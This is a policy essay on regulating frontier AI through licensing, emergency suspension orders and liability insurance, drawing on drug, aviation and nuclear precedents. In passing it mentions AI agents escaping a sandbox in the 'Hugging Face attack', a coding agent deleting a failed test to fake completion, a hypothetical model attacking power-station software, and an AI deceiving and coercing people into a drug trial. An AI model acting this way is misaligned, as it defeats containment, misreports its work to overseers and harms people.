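The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law in 1973. About 42 new drugs a year had reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year did between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model of the earlier period, used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He found little sign that it had kept useless drugs away from patients. He estimated that it cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

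Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that research productivity had dropped about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so the American law was probably responsible for only part of the decline. Peltzman's claim about useless drugs looks even weaker, because the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about 30 percent of them ineffective.

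Lives lost to delay are hard to count. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Europe, could have saved 10,000 Americans a year. But it also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The 1992 reform gives better evidence because it changed the speed of review much more than the standard of proof. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

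These studies support the conclusion that requiring proof probably did some good, and that slow reviews did harm officials had little reason to notice. Patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know they were waiting, while a reviewer who approves a dangerous one may have to explain the decision to Congress.

### What carries over to AI models

The burden of proof carries over well to AI, and the argument for it is stronger there than in medicine. A patient who takes a risky drug mostly risks their own health, whereas an attack carried out with an AI model would hurt people who had never used it. The rule on human trials is also useful because it covers experiments that may injure someone before there is a product to sell. A law could require permission for the riskiest internal tests, such as hacking exercises with weakened safeguards, but not for ordinary programming.

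The FDA judges drugs by agreed trial outcomes, but regulators have no such agreed outcomes for frontier AI models. Researchers can measure whether novices do better at laboratory work with a model than with a search engine, but no trial can include the outcome that matters, a mass-casualty attack. They have to use laboratory performance as a substitute, and there is no agreement on how much improvement is too much. The FDA also approves each drug for named conditions, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

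Frontier models also change far more often than drugs do, so if a license covered only one version, the authority would receive more applications than it could handle. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a medical device, including one that contains AI, together with a plan for future changes to it. A frontier license could work similarly. Developers could update a model within agreed limits without new approval, but would have to apply again for a large gain in ability. Those limits are much harder to define for a model that can write software than for a tool that reads X-rays.

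### Safety cases as the evidence

Where there is no agreed trial, a developer could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl, Gaurav Sett and colleagues proposed this for frontier AI in 2024. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators in the early 1990s, and it still does.

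Suppose a developer claims that selling access to its model will not give novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the ability, citing trials in which novices who used it did no better than novices without it. If the model does have the ability, the developer could argue instead that its safeguards block dangerous requests, and report how many hours skilled attackers needed to get past them. It might add that its staff would notice an attack and close the account. The authority could then look for the weakest step in the argument. If the same developer applied to publish the weights, only the argument about ability would still apply, because users could remove the safeguards and the developer could not monitor their use.

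Safety cases let developers use new tests without waiting for new regulations. Their weakness is that the company writing the argument wants to conclude that its system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, less than two years after its safety case was finished. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI regulator would need staff who look for flaws in the argument, and preferably a rival team paid to write the case against release.

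### Proposals, from a veto to a ban

Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of whom worked at AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the early academic case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that misuse of a released model is hard to stop, and that models spread quickly. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly by licensing release and perhaps also training. They saw licensing as an option for the most dangerous models and warned that a badly designed system could slow innovation.

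In December 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill, which later lapsed, resembled the drug law of 1938 more than that of 1962. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have run a government-designed test and sent the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. It would have measured these risks against what a person could do without the model. It could not have required tests for any other risk, a sensible limit that would have kept officials from reviewing a model's politics. A developer could have demanded a second review, also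 of up to 90 days, so a disputed case might have taken half a year.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing an advanced system. Developers would not have to pass the tests to release a system, but they would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they didn't take part.

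The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 goes much further. It would pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before advanced systems were deployed (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would also permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", in the words of the sponsors' press release (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

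The press release defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' summary three weeks earlier had covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, WLRN reported. The narrower wording still leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field. If it is with an average person, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, so the ambiguity would have to be fixed. A developer would also have to know before a training run whether the resulting model would meet the definition.

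The best argument for a ban is that nobody knows what evidence would show a superintelligent system to be safe, so any license would be a guess. A strict licensing law would have much the same effect for now, because developers who couldn't prove their systems safe would get no license. Supporters of a ban can answer that officials would face heavy commercial pressure to accept weak evidence, and that a ban would be harder to weaken. But licensing could respond to better evidence without a new act of Congress, and it would not need a definition of superintelligence precise enough to support a 20-year prison sentence. Licensing therefore looks like the better law, provided that the authority is willing to refuse licenses.

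### The voluntary system of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a process that resembles licensing but lacks its legal power. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing.

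Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that the draft order had allowed 90 days and companies had pushed for 14. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final order includes neither the FDA's power to refuse approval nor a published standard. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order doesn't settle what happens if officials and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out. In theory, the developer may go ahead.

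On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, and the department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI had planned a broad release but agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies. After more testing and meetings, the administration cleared the wider launch on 7 July for release on 9 July.

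The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now effectively need permission. The center is a liberal think tank that regularly criticizes Trump, but its account of the incentives is convincing. A company that had just watched Anthropic lose access to its own market would struggle to treat a government request as optional. The administration finished its detailed framework by early August, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026) by Adam Conner, who also wrote the center's article. Without the published text, developers can't contest the standards, and voters can't tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. The center gives the example of an administration that secretly names one political party's national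 committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's.

A licensing statute would at least have to state the grounds for refusal and allow an appeal. A later section discusses whether courts would treat the license as a prior restraint on speech.

### What government testers have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested GPT-5.6 for the administration, had completed about 40 evaluations by this spring, some on unnamed, unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, also by agreement with developers, and has no power to block a release.

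When the American and British testing bodies examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, the American team found that it solved 45 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. OpenAI released it on schedule. The two bodies' attempts to break safeguards have had clearer effects. In 2025 the American body, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser, which together let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute found ways around Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological questions, and Anthropic changed the filters' design.

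These were valuable repairs, but no company had to cancel a product because of them. Government pressure clearly changed the release of GPT-5.6 by restricting access for 13 days, but it is much less clear that the testing made anyone safer. The wider launch was due on 9 July, the same day as the first recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. A competent review could still have missed this danger if it covered only the product as customers would use it, with its normal safeguards.

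### What a three-month delay is worth

Some invented numbers help to show when a review is worth the wait. Suppose that holding back a new model costs society $2 billion a month in lost benefits to its users and its developer. A three-month review then costs $6 billion. Suppose also that the model might cause $1 trillion of harm, and that review would catch and prevent half of such cases. The review breaks even when the chance of that harm is 1.2 percent:

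$1 trillion × 1.2% × 50% = $6 billion

The general formula for the break-even probability is

p = (months of delay × monthly cost) ÷ (size of harm × share of cases prevented)

| Review | Cost of delay | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, prevents half of cases, $1 trillion harm | $6 billion | 1.2% |
| One month, prevents half | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| Three months, prevents one in ten | $6 billion | 6% |
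| Three months, prevents half, $10 trillion harm | $6 billion | 0.12% |

The 1.2 percent chance applies to a single model. If developers released ten such models in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe without review would be about 11 percent. Someone who thinks the chance per model is far lower than 1.2 percent should oppose a three-month review of every model, unless the possible harm is much greater than $1 trillion. The harm might be that large. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million in this kind of calculation, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 77,000 deaths, and a severe engineered pandemic could kill many more people than that.

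Choosing which models to review matters more than any of these adjustments. If nine of ten models are harmless and the tenth has a 2 percent chance of causing the $1 trillion harm, reviewing all ten for three months costs $60 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm. If a quick screening test can pick out the dangerous model, reviewing it alone costs $6 billion for the same benefit. The NSA's classified tests are meant to screen models this way for cyber risk.

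The example leaves out several things. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model the following month, stopping the first prevents much less harm. A review that wrongly holds back safe models also does more harm than the table shows. In review's favour, developers already spend time on their own tests, so only the extra wait counts as delay. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the GPT-5.6 preview, according to *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, and officials could have worked alongside it. Adding a 90-day wait to that would be hard on developers. The forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* complains that 90 days is longer than "an entire product cycle".

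This suggests a system like the 1938 drug law for models offered over the internet. The developer would give notice and could proceed after 30 days unless the authority objected with reasons, so an official couldn't block a model just by ignoring the notice. An overworked authority might let bad models through, but it could still act against them later. If screening has flagged a model, the developer should need explicit approval before publishing its weights, as drug makers have needed for new drugs since 1962.

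### Would licenses protect the leading companies?

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). This position again invites the charge of regulatory capture. Drug regulation gives that charge some support, since Grabowski and Vernon found that the largest firms accounted for a growing share of pharmaceutical innovation after 1962.

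For a newcomer, waiting is a bigger problem than paperwork. The start-up in the earlier example spent $700 million in its last year, so it would spend about $175 million during a three-month review, before its new model earned anything. OpenAI could keep selling its previous model in the meantime. A large company can also survive one refusal.

Defenders reply that few companies can afford a frontier training run anyway, so a license adds little to an already enormous barrier. That doesn't help the few start-ups that are close to competing with the leaders, but specific measures could. The FDA waives its fee for a small company's first application, and an AI authority could do the same and review first-time applicants before anyone else. The 2024 Senate bill included a statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but only as Congress's opinion, which has no legal force.

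Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits on American releases could give Chinese developers an advantage. A licensing requirement can apply to any company that sells in the United States, as the FDA's rules do to foreign drug makers, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights or selling elsewhere. This weakens the case for long delays to models that foreign rivals can already match. The objection is weaker for a model well ahead of theirs, where any undetected danger would also be newest.

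The unwritten system of 2026 probably favors established companies more than a statute would. Officials approved the 20 or so companies that could use GPT-5.6 first, and those companies got a head start of almost two weeks on their competitors. A newcomer without contacts in the White House had no application to file and no deadline to rely on.

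## Emergency power to suspend a model

Any review before release will miss some dangers, and a model can become more dangerous later, when its developer adds a tool or someone finds a way around its safeguards. A government therefore needs a way to stop a model that people already use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no law written for this purpose, so it used export controls against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it.

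Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would set up a procedure for such cases. The details below come from the bill that went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and Trahan's revision may change them.

### The trigger, the two orders and the courts

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. That could cover a model that might help someone build a weapon three years from now, because the risk arguably exists today even though no attack is close. A court might read "imminent" as requiring more urgency, but the definition doesn't clearly require it.

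The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The bill sets no minimum notice period. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.

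A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who publishes none can issue an order without this assessment.

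The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer but must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence".

No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that thinks the Secretary is punishing it for its model's political answers would probably have to wait for a final order. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which decides whether the Secretary acted lawfully and gave a reasoned explanation. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

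Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The large laboratory in the earlier example, with $30 billion of revenue over three years, takes in about $27 million a day, so it might find it more profitable to pay than to comply. The criminal penalty is a better deterrent, because an executive who willfully directs a violation could go to prison for up to ten years.

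### An invented case

Suppose a licensed verifier finds on 1 March that a widely used model will attack the control software of power stations if a user phrases the request in a certain way. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer says it needs several weeks to fix the problem. The Secretary blocks the model from operating other software but lets customers keep using it to write text and answer questions.

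| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Last day for the verifier's referral |
| 5 March | The Secretary notifies the developer and asks for a repair |
| 8 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 11 March | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 15 March | The developer asks for a hearing, three days before the deadline |
| 14 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide; the Secretary upholds the order |
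| 20 April | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
| 22 April | The developer sues; the court has until 2 May to set a schedule |
| 1 June | The developer submits a repair and applies for rescission |
| 15 June | Last day for the Secretary to answer |
| 19 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 17 October | Latest end of a first renewal |

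Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. If the repair works, the Secretary must rescind the order in June. If attackers can still get around the repair, the Secretary can use the new test results to justify renewing the order in July.

The developer in this example waits 43 days before it can go to court. A quick repair could get the order lifted sooner. If the developer had applied for rescission on 22 March with a working fix, the Secretary would have had to answer by 5 April. The Secretary has a good reason to hold the hearing on time, because there can be no final order without a decision, and the provisional order would end on 22 April at the latest.

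### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order to stop a model works only if the company can carry it out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. This is fairly easy for one copy on the developer's own computers, but harder when the same model runs in several cloud companies' data centers and inside other firms' products.

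The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, rightly argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu describes this as a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, but under the bill's text the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred.

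The bill covers serious incidents, such as a system's unintended conduct killing ten people or causing $100 million in economic damage, but it may also cover trivial ones. It treats a system as out of control if the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. That could include a programming agent that deletes a failed test to make its work look finished. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a shutdown in that case would be unlawful, but the bill still gives officials many occasions to intervene.

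Under Lieu's bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for a second order, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act. But the shutdown order has no expiry date.

The two bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another statute could authorize such action only if it expressly mentioned section 8, and Lieu's bill doesn't. If Congress wants both bills, it should specify which Secretary decides.

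### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code.

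The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses to provide information or access, or to take a required measure, faces the fines described earlier. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

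These powers are broader than those in section 8 because they don't depend on an imminent catastrophe. They are also less suited to an emergency, because the AI Act sets no timetable for moving from a request to a recall and, for general-purpose models, has no equivalent of the 45-day provisional order. The powers apply mainly to models on the European market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a dangerous test inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

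By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted or recalled a general-purpose model or fined its provider. It may have sent requests for information, which it doesn't have to announce.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA had to decide whether to ground the 737 MAX before anyone had finished investigating the two crashes. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, it ordered airlines to explain in their flight manuals how to respond to the fault. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

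The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it. On 13 March, satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and wreckage from the second crash pointed to a similar cause. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day.

The regulators that acted first didn't know the cause either, but two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff within five months, which was unlikely to be a coincidence. The FAA wanted evidence of a link, and passengers bore the risk until it had some.

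The case also shows why "imminent" should not be defined too narrowly. Fifteen crashes over several decades averages one every few years, so in December 2018 an official could honestly have said that no crash was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act's looser definition, a comparable risk from an AI model would probably justify an order. A better definition would cover any harm that could happen before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

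The grounding lasted 616 days in the United States while Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training. Under section 8's timetable, a suspension that long would need a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. This would require a lot of paperwork, but it would also make an official justify the suspension again every three months.

Aviation also has a quicker check on emergency decisions. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the independent NTSB to review whether an emergency exists. The Board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the suspension doesn't apply while the appeal continues. Lieu's bill has the same two time limits, but the Secretary who issued the order would conduct the review.

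### Hard cases

Models with published weights are the hardest to suspend. A section 8 order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It also covers altered versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it doesn't bind a stranger who has already downloaded the weights and runs them independently. A recall by the Commission couldn't retrieve that copy either, so an emergency order for these models has to come before the weights are published.

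Internal use is easier to stop, but only if officials know about it. Section 8 applies to every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, which have no verifier and don't have to file summaries of internal risk. The Secretary would learn about internal use at these companies mainly from incident reports and informants. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wants to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. Such rules would help more than a suspension because they would apply before an agent escaped.

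Suddenly suspending a model can harm its customers. The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and American customers also lost access because restricting use by nationality alone was difficult, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains. Section 8 would allow narrower orders, limited to certain uses or means of access. But the Secretary wouldn't have to weigh the harm from the suspension itself, such as harm to a hospital whose software relies on the model. Lieu's bill is better here because it would require companies to warn users where practicable, and officials writing the rules would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure.

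At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified material. That is fair to the developer, but if the best evidence is an intercepted message between terrorists, the Secretary might leave it out to keep it secret and defend the order with weaker evidence. Federal criminal courts can let prosecutors replace classified documents with summaries. Congress could allow something similar here and give lawyers with security clearances full access to the documents.

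The public would see less, because the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions if necessary, but not provisional ones. A model could be unavailable for weeks without any official explanation. Publishing at least the existence and scope of each provisional order would reveal little to an attacker.

### Too vague, or too late?

The text gives critics good reason to fear abuse. The standard for issuing an order is loose, the Secretary's own department hears the first appeal, and 45 days is a long time to lose a product in a market where models quickly become outdated. The threat of an order alone may make a company give in to an unrelated demand.

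The opposite complaint is that an order under section 8 would come too late. The Hugging Face attack lasted five days, and OpenAI didn't identify its agents as the source until a week after the attack ended. An emergency order couldn't have stopped it, but might have prevented OpenAI from running the same test again. A verifier can also take three days to make a referral, more than half the length of that attack.

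Congress can address much of both complaints by letting the Secretary act quickly and requiring a quick outside review. An independent panel or a judge could review the claimed emergency within a week, as the NTSB does, and suspend an order that has no serious evidence behind it. This would be safer than a stricter trigger, which would leave a cautious official waiting for a second disaster. It wouldn't help with attacks that finish before anyone notices them, which only better containment and monitoring can address.

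A quick review would protect developers only if officials had to use section 8. The exclusivity clause applies when an official acts wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a review of "diversion risks" (the danger that technology will reach the wrong hands) when he withdrew the June controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A future Secretary could give the same reason and avoid the hearing, the time limits and the written finding. Congress could prevent this by applying section 8's protections to any order that takes a frontier model away from customers in the United States, whatever reason the government gives.

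## Liability and insurance

Under liability law, a court decides who pays after a model has hurt somebody, whereas an official who suspends a model must first decide that it is dangerous. A developer that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and nobody in government has to approve the model or read its answers beforehand.

### Fault and strict liability

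Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which can injure others even when people do them carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

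The choice between negligence and strict liability matters because nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. Under negligence, a developer could take every established precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent better precautions, and courts would not have to work out what reasonable care means in such a new field.

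Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI understand their models far better than officials do, which favors liability. Running costs probably favor it too, since courts act only after harm while a regulator has to check everyone. But victims of an engineered disease might never learn that someone had used a model to help design it, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Both problems favor regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

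### A safeguard the firm declines to buy

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court might order it to pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

Suppose that an AI developer can lose at most $20 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $300 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. Under strict liability, the safeguard is worth:

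To society: 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

To the firm: 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million

The firm declines the safeguard because it would need $60 billion at stake before the safeguard paid for itself. Google's parent company has much more than that to lose, so the problem is worst at smaller developers, unless the possible harm runs into trillions of dollars.

Negligence works a little better here, provided that a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care. A firm that bought the safeguard would then avoid liability altogether. For a firm with $20 billion to lose, that is worth 1 percent of that amount, or $200 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. But a firm with just over $30 billion to lose would now buy it. Shavell found that, in general, negligence gives injurers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does when they can't pay in full.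 This counts against strict liability for precautions that courts already recognize, but not for those that nobody has invented yet.

Insurance can change the result, as long as the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place and charges a fair premium.

| Liability rule and insurance | Value of the safeguard to the firm | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $100 million | No |
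| Negligence, no insurance | $200 million | No |
| Strict liability, $40 billion of insurance | $300 million | Breaks even |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of insurance | $500 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of insurance, insurer can't observe the safeguard | Nothing | No |

Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful than it would be without insurance, if the policy gives full cover and the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. But if insurance is optional, the firm may buy none, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

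### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a huge one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

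The Hugging Face attack would suit such an award, because the agents escaped their sandbox but did limited damage. A jury would still have to estimate the risk of greater harm. If it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent in Weil's example, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of risk, and that a jury can at least study how the system failed. This is fair, but a jury has to set a specific amount, whereas a regulator can often act on a rough estimate.

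The legal obstacles are harder. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rule that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but they can't change the constitutional limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Courts might strike down Weil's award because it is for a risk to the whole public.

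The calculation also works only if every dangerous release leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Raising the award to $20 billion would correct this, but that would take everything the developer in the earlier example had, and a smaller developer couldn't pay it. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare. Developers might also learn to prevent the small, visible failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the award should therefore depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

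Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They pointed out that courts change legal doctrine slowly and that an overconfident developer may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. They also worried that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize any wider benefits directly. He would deal with slow courts and overconfident developers through legislation, including compulsory insurance.

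### Insurers as private regulators

Weil's plan would require more insurance cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor show enough capital of its own couldn't release the model. The requirement would work much like a license, except that an insurer with its own money at risk would decide.

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurers could do this well. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would turn a remote loss they might ignore into a bill they have to pay now.

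Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges cases where insurers charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risk and encouraging developers to use one specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. A developer could not use a "pure captive", an insurer it owns by itself, because the company would still bear the risk.

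The insurance market is far from ready. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1 percent of the $40 billion that the firm in the example would need to break even. Insurers and developers would also have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts that they will dispute this.

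### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so companies were reluctant to build reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each plant at first had to buy $60 million of private insurance, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher, and the government covered up to $500 million more. From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's share with a pool paid for by the industry.

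Each large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, whichever plant failed, up to a limit of about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After a $3 billion accident, the plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would pay about $26 million per reactor to cover the rest. With a surcharge for legal costs, the insurance and the owners' payments could come to more than $16 billion, the total given in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

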